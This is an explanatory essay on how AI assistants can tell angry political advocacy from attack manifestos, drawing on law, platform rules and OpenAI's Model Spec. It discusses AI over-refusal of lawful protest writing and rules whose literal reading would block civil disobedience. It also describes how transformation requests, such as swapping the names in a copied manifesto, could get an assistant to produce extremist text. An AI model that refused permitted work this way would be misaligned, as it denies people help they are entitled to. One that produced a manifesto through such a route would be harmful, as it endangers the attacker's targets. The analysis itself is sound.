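# Telling legitimate advocacy from attack manifestos when users ask AI for help with writing

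## What has to be told apart, and why it is difficult

People routinely use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to write protest flyers, petitions, open letters and declarations for new parties. A very small number want a text that justifies or announces violence they intend to commit. An assistant that helps with every request will eventually help one of them, but refusing whatever sounds angry or radical would fail far more people who have done nothing wrong. Developers therefore have to decide which requests an assistant should refuse, and how it can recognize them from a draft and a few messages, which are often the only evidence.

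Texts written for attacks share some features, which researchers have catalogued. But extreme demands and furious language, the features most people would look for first, are poor guides. Some of the most admired political documents make extreme demands, and at least one notorious killer's essay is not written in furious language.

### The terms

Advocacy writing is text that argues for a political, social or religious cause and seeks support by lawful or non-violent means, however angry its tone. Human-rights lawyers use the word "advocacy" in a narrower sense. In *Threshold test* (2022), a one-page guide to the UN's Rabat Plan of Action on incitement to hatred, it requires an intention to promote hatred of a group in public. A manifesto is a public declaration of the aims and grievances of a person or group. The word doesn't imply violence, and political parties and art movements regularly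 issue manifestos.

An attack manifesto is a text written to accompany, justify or announce an act of violence against people. *The Contagion and Copycat Effect in Transnational Far-right Terrorism* (Kupper, Christensen and colleagues, 2022), a study of ten attackers, uses the term "targeted violence manifesto" for much the same thing: a communication intended to justify violence against a specific target, usually written by a single author before the event. Most of that definition depends on what the author means to do, but the assistant has only the text. If two people wrote the same five paragraphs of grievance and only one was planning an attack, only that person would have written an attack manifesto.

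Violent extremism is the use or support of violence against an out-group or the state as a necessary means to a group's ends. The word "necessary" matters because extremists, according to the writer J. M. Berger, see their own group's success as inseparable from hostile acts against another (cited in Pandith and Lipkind, *Drawing Lessons from Efforts at Moderating Extremism*). Governments have never agreed on a definition. Emmerson (2016), then the UN's expert on human rights and counter-terrorism, compared several in *Report of the Special Rapporteur*. Australia's covered the use or support of violence for ideological, religious or political goals. The United Kingdom defined plain "extremism" as vocal or active opposition to fundamental values such as democracy and the rule of law, whether or not it involved violence. A pamphlet that argues peacefully for absolute monarchy is outside the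 Australian definition but quite possibly inside the British one. Four years later Emmerson's successor, Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, still found the definition "opaque and deeply contested", as the Charity and Security Network reported. A developer who adopts a definition like the British one is choosing, perhaps without noticing, to refuse people help because of their opinions.

Incitement is speech that urges others to commit violence or another crime, as a given law defines it. It overlaps with the attack manifesto, but an author can justify a killing without urging anyone to act.

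Radicalisation is the process by which a person comes to adopt a violent extremist ideology. Emmerson writes that many prevention programmes treat this process as a fixed path with identifiable markers, and so mistake things that looked significant in hindsight for predictors. On his account, people radicalise in individual and non-linear ways, with no single determining feature. An angry draft is therefore weak evidence that its author has reached some stage on the way to violence.

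### Aims, tone and violence

Readers of political texts tend to confuse radical aims, a heated tone, and the author's endorsement of violence, though each can occur without the others.

The United States *Declaration of Independence*, quoted here from the National Archives' transcription, has radical aims and endorses force. It asserts a right and a duty "to throw off" a despotic government and claims for the new states "full Power to levy War". Yet the prose is patient. It grants that nobody should change a long-established government for "light and transient causes", sets out the complaints against the king one at a time, and records that petitions for redress had brought only further injury. The last complaint is less restrained. It accuses the king of stirring up revolt and trying to set Native Americans on the frontier settlers, and it calls the Native Americans "merciless Indian Savages".

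That structure, a long list of wrongs followed by reluctant resort to force, also appears in attack manifestos. Ware (2020), in *Testament to Murder*, compared six far-right examples and found that every author presented his violence as self-defence and a last resort, as the Continental Congress did. A reader therefore also has to look at who is to suffer the violence and who claims the authority for it. The Congress spoke as an assembly of representatives, against a government and its armies, and described the British people as "Enemies in War, in Peace Friends". Ware's six authors were justifying the murder of worshippers, shoppers and young people at a summer camp. Even so, the definition of violent extremism given above, read literally, covers the Declaration. An assistant should not refuse to summarise it for a pupil, so the age of a text and the purpose of a request must count too.

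Two of the four chapters of *The Communist Manifesto* deal with rival socialist writings and the Communists' position towards other opposition parties, but Marx and Engels also declare that Communists can reach their ends "only by the forcible overthrow of all existing social conditions". This endorses force in general terms, without naming a person to attack, a place or a time. Endorsements of violence range from a theory that revolutions need force to a statement of whom the author will kill and when, and a rule that treats them all alike will cover a good part of the history of political thought.

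Martin Luther King Jr. defended breaking unjust laws and rejected violence. In *Letter from a Birmingham Jail*, he accepts an ordinance requiring a parade permit but considers it unjust when officials use it to preserve segregation and deny citizens peaceful protest. He says that anyone who breaks an unjust law must do so "openly, lovingly" and accept the penalty. An assistant that treated any encouragement to break the law as a danger sign would hesitate to help with a modern version of this letter, and with most writing in the tradition of civil disobedience.

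Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", killed three people in the United States with home-made bombs. In April 1995 the *New York Times* published a letter in which he promised to stop if a major newspaper or magazine printed his manifesto (Conley, 2022, *Terrorists Read Your Articles, Too*). The essay is a long, mostly dry criticism of industrial technology, and many stretches could pass for the work of an eccentric academic. It counts as an attack manifesto because of his bombings. Despite its dry style, the Norwegian attacker Anders Breivik later worked several passages from it into his own text, as Kupper and colleagues note.

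Angry writing with a peaceful aim is far more common than calm writing tied to violence, and it rarely becomes famous. For example, a tenants' leaflet, half of it in capitals, might call the landlord a parasite and demand that he repair the boiler. The demand is modest and the leaflet contains no violence, but a program that counts hostile words would score it as far more hostile than Kaczynski's manifesto.

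Of the three properties, endorsement of violence against people is closest to what a developer wants to catch, but its boundary is also unclear. Emmerson insists that governments must protect the peaceful pursuit of an agenda they consider extreme, but concedes there is a "dangerous grey zone" between peaceful expression and incitement, which includes speech that calls for no action but prepares the ideological ground for it. Some of what people ask assistants to write will fall in that zone.

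### What the text does for an attacker

An attack manifesto has uses that ordinary political writing does not, and they explain why a developer might not let its AI write one even for somebody who seems unlikely to act. An attacker can use a manifesto to explain the act, gain fame, show sympathisers that he is one of them, and encourage them to carry out attacks too. He can also use it to shape the story that follows, particularly if he is dead or in custody when journalists start asking questions. Kupper and colleagues think this is one reason several attackers wrote interviews with themselves, which news outlets then reproduced. *Prolific, Digital, and Violent* gives a compatible list of uses: inspiration, tactical instruction and notoriety. All the attackers in Ware's six cases survived, and Ware thinks this was often deliberate, because a living attacker can keep spreading his ideas.

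Later attackers have acted on this encouragement. Breivik killed 77 people in Norway in 2011 and released a document of more than 1,500 pages. GNET (2024), a research network on extremism and technology, considers the pairing of a manifesto with an attack his defining legacy. The man who killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 used the same method, added a livestream, and became the model for others. His name appears in later manifestos far more often than any other. In May 2022 a gunman killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and left a manifesto with much of its text copied from the Christchurch one.

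Estimates of how much the Buffalo attacker copied from the Christchurch document depend on the measure. Kupper and colleagues compared the self-interviews in the two documents and found that 49 of the Buffalo attacker's 67 questions were identical to ones in the earlier document and another 17 were only lightly edited. For the whole text, they cite a count of 23 per cent copied word for word, made by the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that tracks hate groups. *The Buffalo Attack* (Amarasingam, Argentino and Macklin, 2022) puts the identical share at 67 per cent. The two counts probably differ in what they treated as a match. Either way, he copied a great deal, in places changing only the names of the targeted group and the country. What he wrote himself was largely practical instruction for future attackers.

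By contrast, the Christchurch attacker copied none of Breivik's 73 interview questions directly, though six of his own resemble them in content. He borrowed Breivik's form and method more than his wording, so a program that searches for known passages would have missed the connection.

Whether the texts cause attacks is harder to establish than whether attackers copy them. The most telling case is that of a Norwegian who attacked a mosque in August 2019. According to Kupper and colleagues, he had reportedly watched the Christchurch video but decided to act only after reading the manifesto eight days before the attack. This is only one case, and a study of ten attackers cannot show how many people read the manifesto and did nothing. The case is still a good reason to treat a polished new attack manifesto as harmful, whatever its author goes on to do.

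Because of this copying, a user may seek an assistant's help with a manifesto without ever asking for one. They may instead supply a text and ask the assistant to change the names, translate it or tidy its structure. Developers call these transformation requests, and they are among the most routine work an assistant does.

### What decides a request

On a large commercial service, a refusal that users attribute to "the AI" can come from any of several layers. The first is the model, which its developer trains on a vast quantity of text and then on examples and ratings of good and bad answers. Those examples and ratings make it tend to help with some requests and decline others. Because these tendencies are learned, rewording a request can change the outcome.

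Written rules shape that training. Developers publish usage policies for customers, and some also publish long documents on how their models should behave. A business that builds a product on a model can add instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Separate filters may check the user's message, the model's answer or both, and can block an answer the model has already produced. Most filters are classifiers, programs that assign a text to a category such as "promotes violent extremism", usually with a score. Human reviewers look at accounts flagged by a filter or a complaint, and can warn the user, close the account or, rarely, contact the police.

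The layers work from different material. A filter may process a single message, the model has the conversation, and a reviewer may have weeks of an account's history but usually reads it after the event. Adding layers stops more dangerous requests but also blocks more lawful ones. Suppose two filters work independently, and each wrongly blocks 1 lawful request in 100 and misses 1 dangerous request in 5. If either can block a request, about 2 lawful requests in 100 are blocked and 1 dangerous request in 25 gets through. Real filters let more dangerous requests through than this, because a company tends to build them from similar examples and they make mistakes on the same texts.

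### Two errors, and who pays for them

A false negative is a dangerous request or text treated as harmless. The people harmed have usually never used the service. They are the attacker's targets and, if the text circulates, his imitators' targets. It is uncertain how much an assistant's help would add. The Buffalo attacker copied and pasted his manifesto, so writing was hardly an obstacle for him. But he did not need to persuade anyone new, and someone who writes poorly and is promoting a new cause might gain more from the help.

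A false positive is a harmless request or text treated as dangerous. When the model itself refuses a request that its own rules, reasonably read, would allow, the error is called over-refusal. In July 2018 the *Liberty County Vindicator*, a small Texas newspaper, was posting the Declaration of Independence on Facebook in twelve parts when Facebook's systems blocked one as hate speech. Kelleher (2018), in *Facebook Reportedly Apologizes After Flagging the Declaration of Independence as Hate Speech*, reports that the paper's managing editor suspected the line about "Indian Savages" and conceded that much of the passage could be considered hateful. If he was right, the filter was triggered by a sentence that really is hateful, rather than by the Declaration's duty to overthrow governments, and it could not take into account that the text was a historical document. Facebook restored the post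 on appeal and apologised.

Unlike a newspaper, most people who are wrongly flagged have no readership to help them protest, and they are not a random sample of the public. Emmerson feared that vague ideas of extremism would be used against religious minorities, human rights defenders, peaceful separatists, indigenous groups and opposition parties, who also have the most reason to write in anger. He cites a BBC report on Channel, a British scheme that mentors people thought at risk of being drawn into terrorism. Channel had received some 7,000 referrals, and panels decided that 80 per cent of the people referred needed no mentoring. Police figures on referrals from April 2012 to December 2015 include 415 children under ten.

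Refusing to help with a flyer harms its author much less than referring them to a counter-terrorism scheme, and the author can still write it unaided. But the harm may extend beyond the author. UN News, in *Violent extremism prevention 'only effective' if human rights are enshrined* (2020), reported Ní Aoláin's warning that many programmes against violent extremism harm human rights and may even "foster radicalization". She was speaking of governments, and it is an open question whether a chatbot's refusal could embitter anyone in the same way.

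## Setting the line: law and the rules of social platforms

A developer looking for a rule does not have to invent one. Courts and legislatures have long had to separate angry politics from incitement, and social platforms have rules for attackers' manifestos. But these rules give different answers for the same text. Take an invented leaflet:

> Ostley Chemicals has poisoned our river for ten years, and the council has let it. In 1981 the Weir Street Brigade burned Ostley's depot to the ground. They were heroes. Where are ours? Petitions got us nothing. On Saturday at noon we block the gates, and we stay until the poison stops.

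Suppose the fire hurt nobody, and the campaigner will hand out the leaflet on Tuesday and post it online. The leaflet encourages a minor crime, the blockade, and praises a serious one, the fire.

### Incitement in American law

The most permissive test comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, told a filmed rally that there might have to be some "revengeance" if the government went on suppressing white people. Ohio convicted him of advocating violence as a means of political reform. The US Supreme Court reversed the conviction and held that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if it is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and likely to succeed. A prosecutor therefore has to show intent, imminence and likelihood.

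The Ostley author certainly intends lawless action, because a blockade is usually illegal and the test isn't limited to violence. Imminence is doubtful. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973) the Court protected a demonstrator who shouted that the crowd would take the street later, since at most he was urging illegal action at some indefinite time. The leaflet gives a day and an hour, but readers have four days to think about it, and the Court has never said how many hours count as imminent. Likelihood depends on whether the campaigner has followers. A conviction looks improbable, and the sentence most likely to lead to one is the call to block the gates, because the praise for arson gives no time.

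The setting could change the result. If someone read the same words through a megaphone to a crowd holding petrol cans outside the depot, a court might well find all three elements.

Most attack manifestos would also pass this test, because they justify a killing and invite others to imitate it without saying when. An author who announces whom he will kill may be guilty of making a threat, which American law treats separately. A developer that adopted *Brandenburg* as its whole policy would therefore help write much of what it wants to avoid. It is free to set stricter rules, because the First Amendment restrains only governments.

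### The UN covenant and the Rabat factors

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects freedom of expression. A state may restrict it only by law, and only where necessary to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, or public health or morals. Article 20 requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that constitutes incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence.

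Since a chemical company is not a national, racial or religious group, the leaflet is outside the Article 20 duty, and a state that wanted to suppress it would have to justify doing so under Article 19. If the leaflet instead targeted a religious minority and its meeting hall, Article 20 would apply. The next step would then be the six-factor test in the *Rabat Plan of Action* (2012), which experts adopted after workshops run by the UN human rights office (OHCHR).

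A court would first consider the context, such as whether anyone had recently attacked the minority, and the speaker's standing with the audience. It would then examine the speaker's intent (under the plan, negligence or recklessness is not enough) and the content and form of the text, including how directly it calls for action. Finally, it would consider the speech's reach and the size of its audience, and how likely harm is and how soon it could follow. According to *Threshold test*, a statement amounts to a crime only if it meets all six criteria, because limits on expression must remain the exception. The altered leaflet's content would count against it, but the leaflet could still fall short of the threshold if its author were an unknown person with thirty readers in a peaceful town.

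The plan is guidance and doesn't bind states. It also doesn't help with the original leaflet, or with manifestos against politicians, executives or women, whom Article 20 doesn't cover.

### Encouragement of terrorism in the United Kingdom

British law is much stricter. Under section 1 of the *Terrorism Act 2006*, publishing a statement that encourages terrorism is an offence punishable by up to 15 years in prison. In *Explanation of offence* (2026), the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, who reports on how these laws work, divides the offence into conduct, a mental element and a defence.

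The prohibited conduct is publishing a statement to members of the public that a reasonable person would be likely to understand as directly or indirectly encouraging terrorism. Glorifying a terrorist act counts as indirect encouragement if the public could reasonably infer that they should emulate it "in existing circumstances". The Reviewer gives the example of circulating a picture of the Christchurch attacker and calling him a "hero". The statute's phrase "in existing circumstances" explains why a historian can admire the American revolutionaries without risk, as nobody would take the praise as advice for today.

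The author must intend to encourage terrorism or be reckless about doing so, but the statement need not have encouraged anyone in fact. Where the prosecution relies on recklessness, a defendant has a defence if he shows that the statement clearly neither expressed his views nor had his endorsement. The Reviewer knows of no reported case in which that defence has arisen.

For the Ostley leaflet, publication and audience are easy to prove. Arson can be terrorism under British law, whose definition includes serious property damage done for a political purpose and meant to influence the government or intimidate a section of the public. The author calls the arsonists heroes and asks "Where are ours?", which sounds like an invitation to emulate them. In the author's favour, a court must read the statement as a whole, and the next lines present standing in front of a gate as the heroic act. A prosecution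 could go either way. Deleting "Where are ours?" would greatly reduce the author's legal risk, and most readers would hardly notice.

Recklessness is enough in Britain but not under the Rabat Plan, and the British offence does not require imminence. Critics want it confined to statements that incite specific crimes or give practical information. The Reviewer has stressed different dangers at different times. In *Terrorism and Protests* (2023), he wrote that terrorism offences should prevent terrorist harm and not some other wrong, such as anti-Semitism. In *The Lessons of Bondi Beach* (2026), a speech given after the murders there, he thought chants such as "Globalise the Intifada" deserved renewed attention, on the precautionary principle that the state should act before harm occurs. The two positions are compatible, but a developer who had read only one of them would probably write a different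 rule depending on which it was.

### Removal in the European Union, and Canada's exclusion for protest

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021) governs the terrorist content that online services must take down. Such content includes material that incites terrorist offences, solicits people to commit them or to join in a terrorist group's activities, teaches people to use weapons or other methods for them, or threatens to commit them. Incitement can be indirect, for example through glorification, but the material must advocate committing offences and thereby cause a danger that somebody will commit one. When a national authority orders removal, the service has one hour to comply. British police can also serve takedown notices, which allow two working days, but the Reviewer calls that provision a "hollow measure" and says nobody has ever used it.

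The regulation exempts material that people disseminate for education, journalism, art or research, or to prevent or counter terrorism. The exemption includes polemic or controversial views expressed in public debate. An assessment has to establish the "true purpose" of the dissemination, so a magazine can't exempt a call to murder by labelling it art.

The leaflet's sentence about heroes is again the problem under these rules. Under the directive that defines the offences, destroying private property is a terrorist offence only if it has a terrorist aim and is likely to endanger life or cause major economic loss. An authority would have to decide whether the Ostley fire qualified and whether praising it now created a real danger. I expect the exemption for polemic would protect the leaflet in most cases, though officials and moderators often have to make such judgements quickly. FRA's *Regulating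 online terrorist content* (2026), a report by the EU's fundamental rights agency, found that the rules were difficult to interpret and that too much content risked being removed. It also found that moderation could disproportionately affect Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often received less scrutiny.

Canada's Criminal Code defines terrorist activity as an act that intentionally causes one of several listed harms, is done for a political, religious or ideological purpose, and is meant to intimidate the public or compel someone to act. The definition explicitly excludes "advocacy, protest, dissent or stoppage of work", but only for one of the listed harms, serious disruption of an essential service. The exclusion does not apply if the protesters intend to cause death, serious injury, danger to life or a serious risk to public health or safety.

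Blocking the gates of a chemical plant would rarely disrupt an essential service, so the Ostley campaigners wouldn't need the exclusion. They would need it if they blockaded a waterworks, and it would protect them as long as they didn't intend to endanger anyone. The protest doesn't have to be lawful, because Canada's Parliament removed the word "lawful" from the bill in 2001 after objections that an illegal strike might otherwise count as terrorism. Canada also treats property damage as terrorist activity only if it is likely to harm people. An arson attack on an empty depot could therefore be terrorism in Britain and ordinary arson in Canada, and praising it would carry a different legal risk in each country.

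### Banned groups

Laws on banned groups can make a sentence criminal whatever else it contains. In Britain the Home Secretary may, with Parliament's approval, ban or "proscribe" an organisation she believes is concerned in terrorism. As the Court of Appeal's *Ammori v SSHD* (2026) sets out, it then becomes an offence to belong to the group, to invite support for it, or to express an opinion supportive of it while reckless as to whether the audience will be encouraged to support it. These offences carry up to 14 years in prison. Publicly displaying an item that arouses reasonable suspicion of support carries up to six months.

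If ministers banned the Weir Street Brigade, displaying a placard that reads "I support the Weir Street Brigade, please write to your councillor" could be a crime, even though the only request on it is to write letters.

Palestine Action is the leading example. The group campaigned against companies it linked to the Israeli arms industry, chiefly the manufacturer Elbit Systems, by breaking into their premises and damaging equipment. In June 2025, activists broke into an air force base and damaged two military planes with spray paint. The government decided to ban the group that day, and the ban took effect on 5 July. The Independent reported that police have since arrested hundreds of people for holding placards that read "I oppose genocide, I support Palestine Action". By June 2026, there had been more than 3,600 arrests linked to support for the group, according to *UK ban on Palestine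 Action is challenged at top court, some protesters arrested* (Tobin, 2026). That was over a third of all terrorism arrests in Britain since September 2001, and the number linked to the group has now passed 4,000. Shops in Britain can also no longer sell Sally Rooney's books, because she plans to give royalties to the group.

In February 2026 three High Court judges ruled the ban unlawful, partly because the group's terrorist acts had not yet reached a scale that justified such interference with free speech and assembly. In June the Court of Appeal reversed that ruling. Its press summary, *Huda Ammori v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), describes a covert organisation that was escalating its campaign and sought to close a lawful business "by intimidation, not persuasion". The appeal judges accepted that the ban would have a "chilling effect" on people afraid that police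 might mistake their views for support, but gave more weight to the risk of future attacks. They also rejected the government's argument that expressions of support for the group had no free-speech protection at all.

Huda Ammori, one of the group's founders, appealed again. The UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Ammori) v Secretary of State* (2026) records that the justices agreed to consider only whether the ban is compatible with the rights to expression and assembly. They heard the case on 4 and 5 November 2026 and had not ruled as of early December, so the ban stands and supporting the group remains an offence.

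Both sides' arguments at that hearing affect how much a developer can infer from a list. Ammori's barrister said that officials had assessed only three of the group's 385 actions over five years as terrorism, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026). The government's barrister replied that serious damage to property can be terrorism without any violence or intent to endanger life. If he is right about the law, a group's presence on the British list doesn't establish that it attacks people, and the definition of an attack manifesto depends on whether it does.

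To detect this kind of offence, an assistant has to know which groups are banned, the date and the user's country; it can't rely on looking for threatening language. The placard was lawful in Britain on 4 July 2025 and potentially criminal the next day, but a user in Chicago may still print it. American law forbids material support for listed foreign groups, including advice given in coordination with them. Independent advocacy remains lawful, a distinction the Supreme Court drew in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). A model whose training data ended in spring 2026 might tell a British user that judges had found the ban unlawful, which could lead to the user's arrest.

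Refusing every request that mentions the subject would also be wrong. The Court of Appeal said the ban does not prevent peaceful protest for the Palestinian cause or against Israel's actions in Gaza, or even demonstrations aimed at Elbit. If a British user asks for the placard, the useful response is probably to explain the offence and offer wording that supports the cause without supporting the group.

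### What social platforms do with manifestos

Platforms have a simpler task in one respect, because an attack has usually happened by the time a manifesto reaches them. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, designates certain attacks as "violating violent events". In 2025, its published rules prohibited glorifying or supporting the perpetrators, as well as content they had produced about the attack, including manifestos. Users could report on the attack, discuss it neutrally or condemn it. That permission covers a user's own writing about the attacker more clearly than it covers a copy of the manifesto.

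YouTube prohibits material that glorifies violent tragedies or praises extremists in order to encourage violence, and it bans links to the manifestos of violent attackers. It makes an exception for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic material, but the uploader has to supply the context, so a bare reading of a manifesto does not qualify just because its title includes the word "documentary". X removes accounts run by perpetrators of mass violence and "may" remove posts that spread their manifestos, which leaves moderators some room to keep a journalist's excerpt. X's rules on violent groups allow discussion for clearly educational or documentary purposes.

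The Ostley leaflet would probably stay up under any of these policies, unless the platform had designated the Brigade or the fire. A moderator might still remove it for inciting violence, a kind of mistake the Oversight Board has often had to correct. The Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, regularly uses the Rabat factors.

In a January 2023 decision, the Board considered a Facebook post from Iran containing the slogan "marg bar Khamenei", literally "death to Khamenei". Meta had removed the post as a threat. The Board ordered Meta to restore it, finding that Iranian protesters used the slogan to mean "down with Khamenei" and that in context it was political rhetoric. In 2024, the Board reviewed Meta's practice of removing the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", whenever users applied it to someone on the company's list of dangerous individuals. The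 word has several meanings, and it accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on Meta's platforms. The Board advised removing posts that used it this way only when they contained other signals of violence or broke another rule.

Later that year the Board reviewed Meta's removal of three posts with footage of victims during the attack on a Moscow concert hall. The Board agreed that the posts broke Meta's rules but ordered Meta to restore them behind warning screens, because the users were informing others or condemning the killers. This reasoning is persuasive for news footage but harder to extend to a complete manifesto, since a later attacker can use the text as a template regardless of why someone reposted it.

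### Fingerprints and New Zealand's ban

Platforms share hashes of terrorist files through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, so that they can find copies quickly. A hash is a short string of characters derived from a file. When a member identifies a terrorist file, it adds the hash to a common database, and other members can check their own services for matches without circulating the file itself. Each company decides what to do about a match under its own rules. The forum first focused on images and videos connected with groups on a UN sanctions list. In 2021 it announced that it would add attackers' manifestos, which are commonly shared as PDFs.

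Changing one letter of a text completely changes an ordinary hash. Other kinds of hash tolerate small edits by giving similar strings to similar files. Neither kind helps much with a new text that makes a familiar argument, and even the Buffalo attacker's heavily copied manifesto might not match in a comparison of whole files. Civil liberties groups also object that outsiders can't inspect the database, so one company's mistake may spread to others unnoticed. A hash identifies a document but not why someone has it, so a match on an AI service could come from an imitator or from a criminology student who uploaded the PDF for a summary.

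Eight days after the Christchurch attack in March 2019, New Zealand's chief censor, David Shanks, banned the attacker's manifesto by classifying it as "objectionable". Knowingly possessing it can bring up to 10 years in prison, and knowingly distributing it up to 14. Shanks said it differed from hateful but lawful speech because its author had written it to inspire further murder. Researchers and journalists could apply for exemptions.

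The Free Speech Coalition, a New Zealand campaign group, called the ban on the Christchurch manifesto an improper use of censorship powers. Its spokesman, Stephen Franks, argued that suppression was riskier than trusting people to recognise evil or madness. A ban can also make a text more alluring, and it makes the public depend on officials and licensed experts to explain what the killer believed. These are serious objections to a ban on reading, but they are weaker against limits on mass distribution, given that a Norwegian attacker reportedly decided to act after reading the manifesto. The ban also could not remove copies held abroad. The Buffalo attacker said he came across the Christchurch material online more than a year after New Zealand had banned the text.

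### Why these rules fit drafts badly

Nearly all of this law and policy concerns text that has reached other people or soon will. A user's draft has no audience yet, so the rules, applied literally, would permit almost anything in it. The British encouragement offence requires publication to the public. The EU regulation requires dissemination to a potentially unlimited number of people and excludes email and private messaging, so an ordinary conversation with an assistant would seem to fall outside it, at least until the user publishes the result. *Prohibiting incitement*, a guide by the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19, includes in its incitement test whether the expression is public and how it is disseminated, and a draft has been neither published nor disseminated.

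Some laws apply earlier. The Terrorism Act 2006 makes it an offence to possess a terrorist publication with a view to distributing it. Under the same Act, any conduct in preparation for terrorism can bring life imprisonment if the person intends to commit or assist an attack, and writing a manifesto for a planned attack could be such conduct. But these offences depend on the person's intent, which a court establishes from searches, messages and witnesses. An assistant usually has to judge intent from a few paragraphs and whatever the user chooses to say about them.

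Judging a draft as if its author had already published it solves only part of the problem. It works fairly well for content, because an assistant can see whether a text calls for violence, names a target or praises a killer as someone to copy. The rest of the tests work badly this way, since the assistant would have to guess the speaker's standing, the size of the audience and the likelihood of harm. It will refuse the Ostley leaflet if it assumes a large, excitable audience, and help with something much worse if it assumes thirty bored commuters.

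Exceptions for journalism, art and condemnation are also harder for an AI assistant to apply than for a platform moderator. A moderator can see that a newspaper has printed an extract from a manifesto beneath a critical article. An assistant asked for "a realistic killer's manifesto for my novel" has only the user's word that the novel exists, and even if it does, anyone can copy a complete manifesto out of it.

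The remedies differ as well. When an EU authority orders a removal, it must give reasons and explain how to challenge the order, and a wrongly deleted post can be restored. When an assistant refuses a request, the user may get a sentence of explanation and no appeal, and no outsider learns that the text might have existed, but the user keeps the draft and can finish it alone. Platform rules also barely cover the assistant's own contribution. A platform that hosts the Ostley leaflet leaves it as the campaigner wrote it, whereas an assistant asked to make it "hit harder" has to decide whether to sharpen the line about the heroes or the one about the gates.

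## What AI developers tell their models to do

AI developers have rules about what an assistant may write when, for example, a campaigner asks it to make a leaflet "hit harder". Their usage policies bind customers, while behaviour documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude guide the model itself. The two can differ, so a model may write something that its user has agreed not to ask for.

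### OpenAI's ban on extremist content

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) assigns every instruction a level of authority. Users and the businesses that build products on the model cannot override rules at the highest level, "root". They can change defaults, which have lower authority.

One root rule forbids content that "praises, endorses, or aids extremist agendas that promote violence". The rule covers only agendas that promote violence, so the model may write a pamphlet that argues peacefully for absolute monarchy. It may also discuss violent agendas critically or factually in contexts such as journalism, history and education.

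OpenAI's main example is a request for a pamphlet to persuade young people to join ISIS. OpenAI wants the model to decline and then offer something related, such as an explanation of how these pamphlets work or advice on recognizing when someone is being drawn in. In the answer OpenAI marks as wrong, the model condemns ISIS and says it doesn't endorse the group's views, but writes the pamphlet anyway. The disclaimer doesn't help, presumably because a recruiter would delete it. In another example, a user asks for propaganda that calls an ethnic group "parasites" and for an explanation of why it is harmful. The model should give a short quotation, label it as propaganda and explain the harm.

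It is harder to tell whether the Spec's rule covers the Ostley leaflet. The leaflet praises the Weir Street Brigade, which burned down a depot without hurting anyone, and the rule defines neither "extremist" nor "violence". A separate root rule might cover the leaflet instead. It forbids the model to help with, encourage or promote illicit behaviour, and blocking a factory's gates is usually illegal. Read literally, that rule would stop the model from writing the leaflet's call to a peaceful blockade, and from helping a modern Martin Luther King. OpenAI almost certainly doesn't intend this, and it tells the model to follow the spirit of its rules as well as the letter. But the examples under this rule concern bombs and a shooting, so they give the model no guidance on civil disobedience.

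### Hatred without violence

Another of OpenAI's root rules forbids slurs, insults and any demeaning or dehumanising language aimed at people because of their race, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability or a similar characteristic, even if the text doesn't mention violence. The rule is wider than Article 20 of the UN covenant because it includes gender. If a user asks for all the reasons why Christians should be put into camps, the model should refuse but offer to discuss religion's role in public life. As with extremism, the model may quote hateful material for criticism or education, so it could reproduce the Declaration's line about "Indian Savages" in a history lesson.

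Landlords and chemical executives are not protected groups, so insults to them come under a weaker rule against gratuitous abuse, which a user can override by asking for the insult. The model may therefore call a landlord a parasite if an angry tenant asks it to, but it must not use that word for an ethnic group. OpenAI draws the same distinction in two examples about flatmate adverts, where the model should leave out "no white people" but may write "no parents".

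This works well for ordinary political anger, since most leaflets attack companies, officials and landlords. It gives less protection when an attacker targets executives or politicians. Only the rules about violence and crime apply then, so a manifesto can dehumanise executives for nine pages without breaking any rule until it mentions killing them.

### Editing a text the user supplies

OpenAI is more lenient about text that users paste in. It tells its models to comply with "limited requests to transform or analyze" such text, even if the result would otherwise be disallowed. These include translating, paraphrasing, summarising, classifying, formatting and correcting grammar. OpenAI reasons that someone who already has a text gains little from a transformed copy, and that other tools can do much of this work. It also notes that some users, such as content moderators, have legitimate reasons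 to ask.

Under this allowance, the model may use only what the user has supplied, and must not add disallowed material or fill in missing parts. The user has to provide the text itself, because the model may not fetch it from a title or a link. These limits apply even when the purpose is research, and the allowance doesn't override OpenAI's other policies, such as the ban on helping with crime. The allowance covers "restricted or sensitive content", which appears to include extremist text, since the extremism rule follows the Spec's heading on sensitive content.

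A criminology student who pastes in the Christchurch manifesto and asks for a summary is the kind of user OpenAI's allowance is meant for. A full translation also seems to be allowed, but OpenAI's reasoning is less convincing in that case, because a translation lets people read the manifesto who couldn't before.

The Buffalo attacker copied a manifesto and changed the names of the targeted group and the country. A request to do the same is even harder to judge. If the user supplies the new names, the model adds no material of its own, yet it produces a new attack manifesto. Replacing names is not among the listed tasks, and the word "limited" gives the model some reason to refuse, but the rule doesn't settle whether it should. Making a violent passage "hit harder" is clearly outside the allowance, because the model would have to supply the extra force itself.

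The allowance and the ban on extremist content are both root rules, and OpenAI tells the model to do nothing when two root rules conflict. If a model treated every request to edit extremist text as such a conflict, the student would not get the summary. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had already called conflicts between rules at the same level a long-term worry.

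### Assuming good intentions

OpenAI tells its models that they should typically "assume best intentions and comply" when a user's intent is unclear and no other rule forbids the request. For example, a model should answer a question about the volume of a spherical bomb with a one-metre radius, since the question is only geometry. But it should refuse to do the same calculation if the user says they need the figure to buy enough explosives, because OpenAI regards helping a user who has declared a criminal purpose as implicitly endorsing that purpose.

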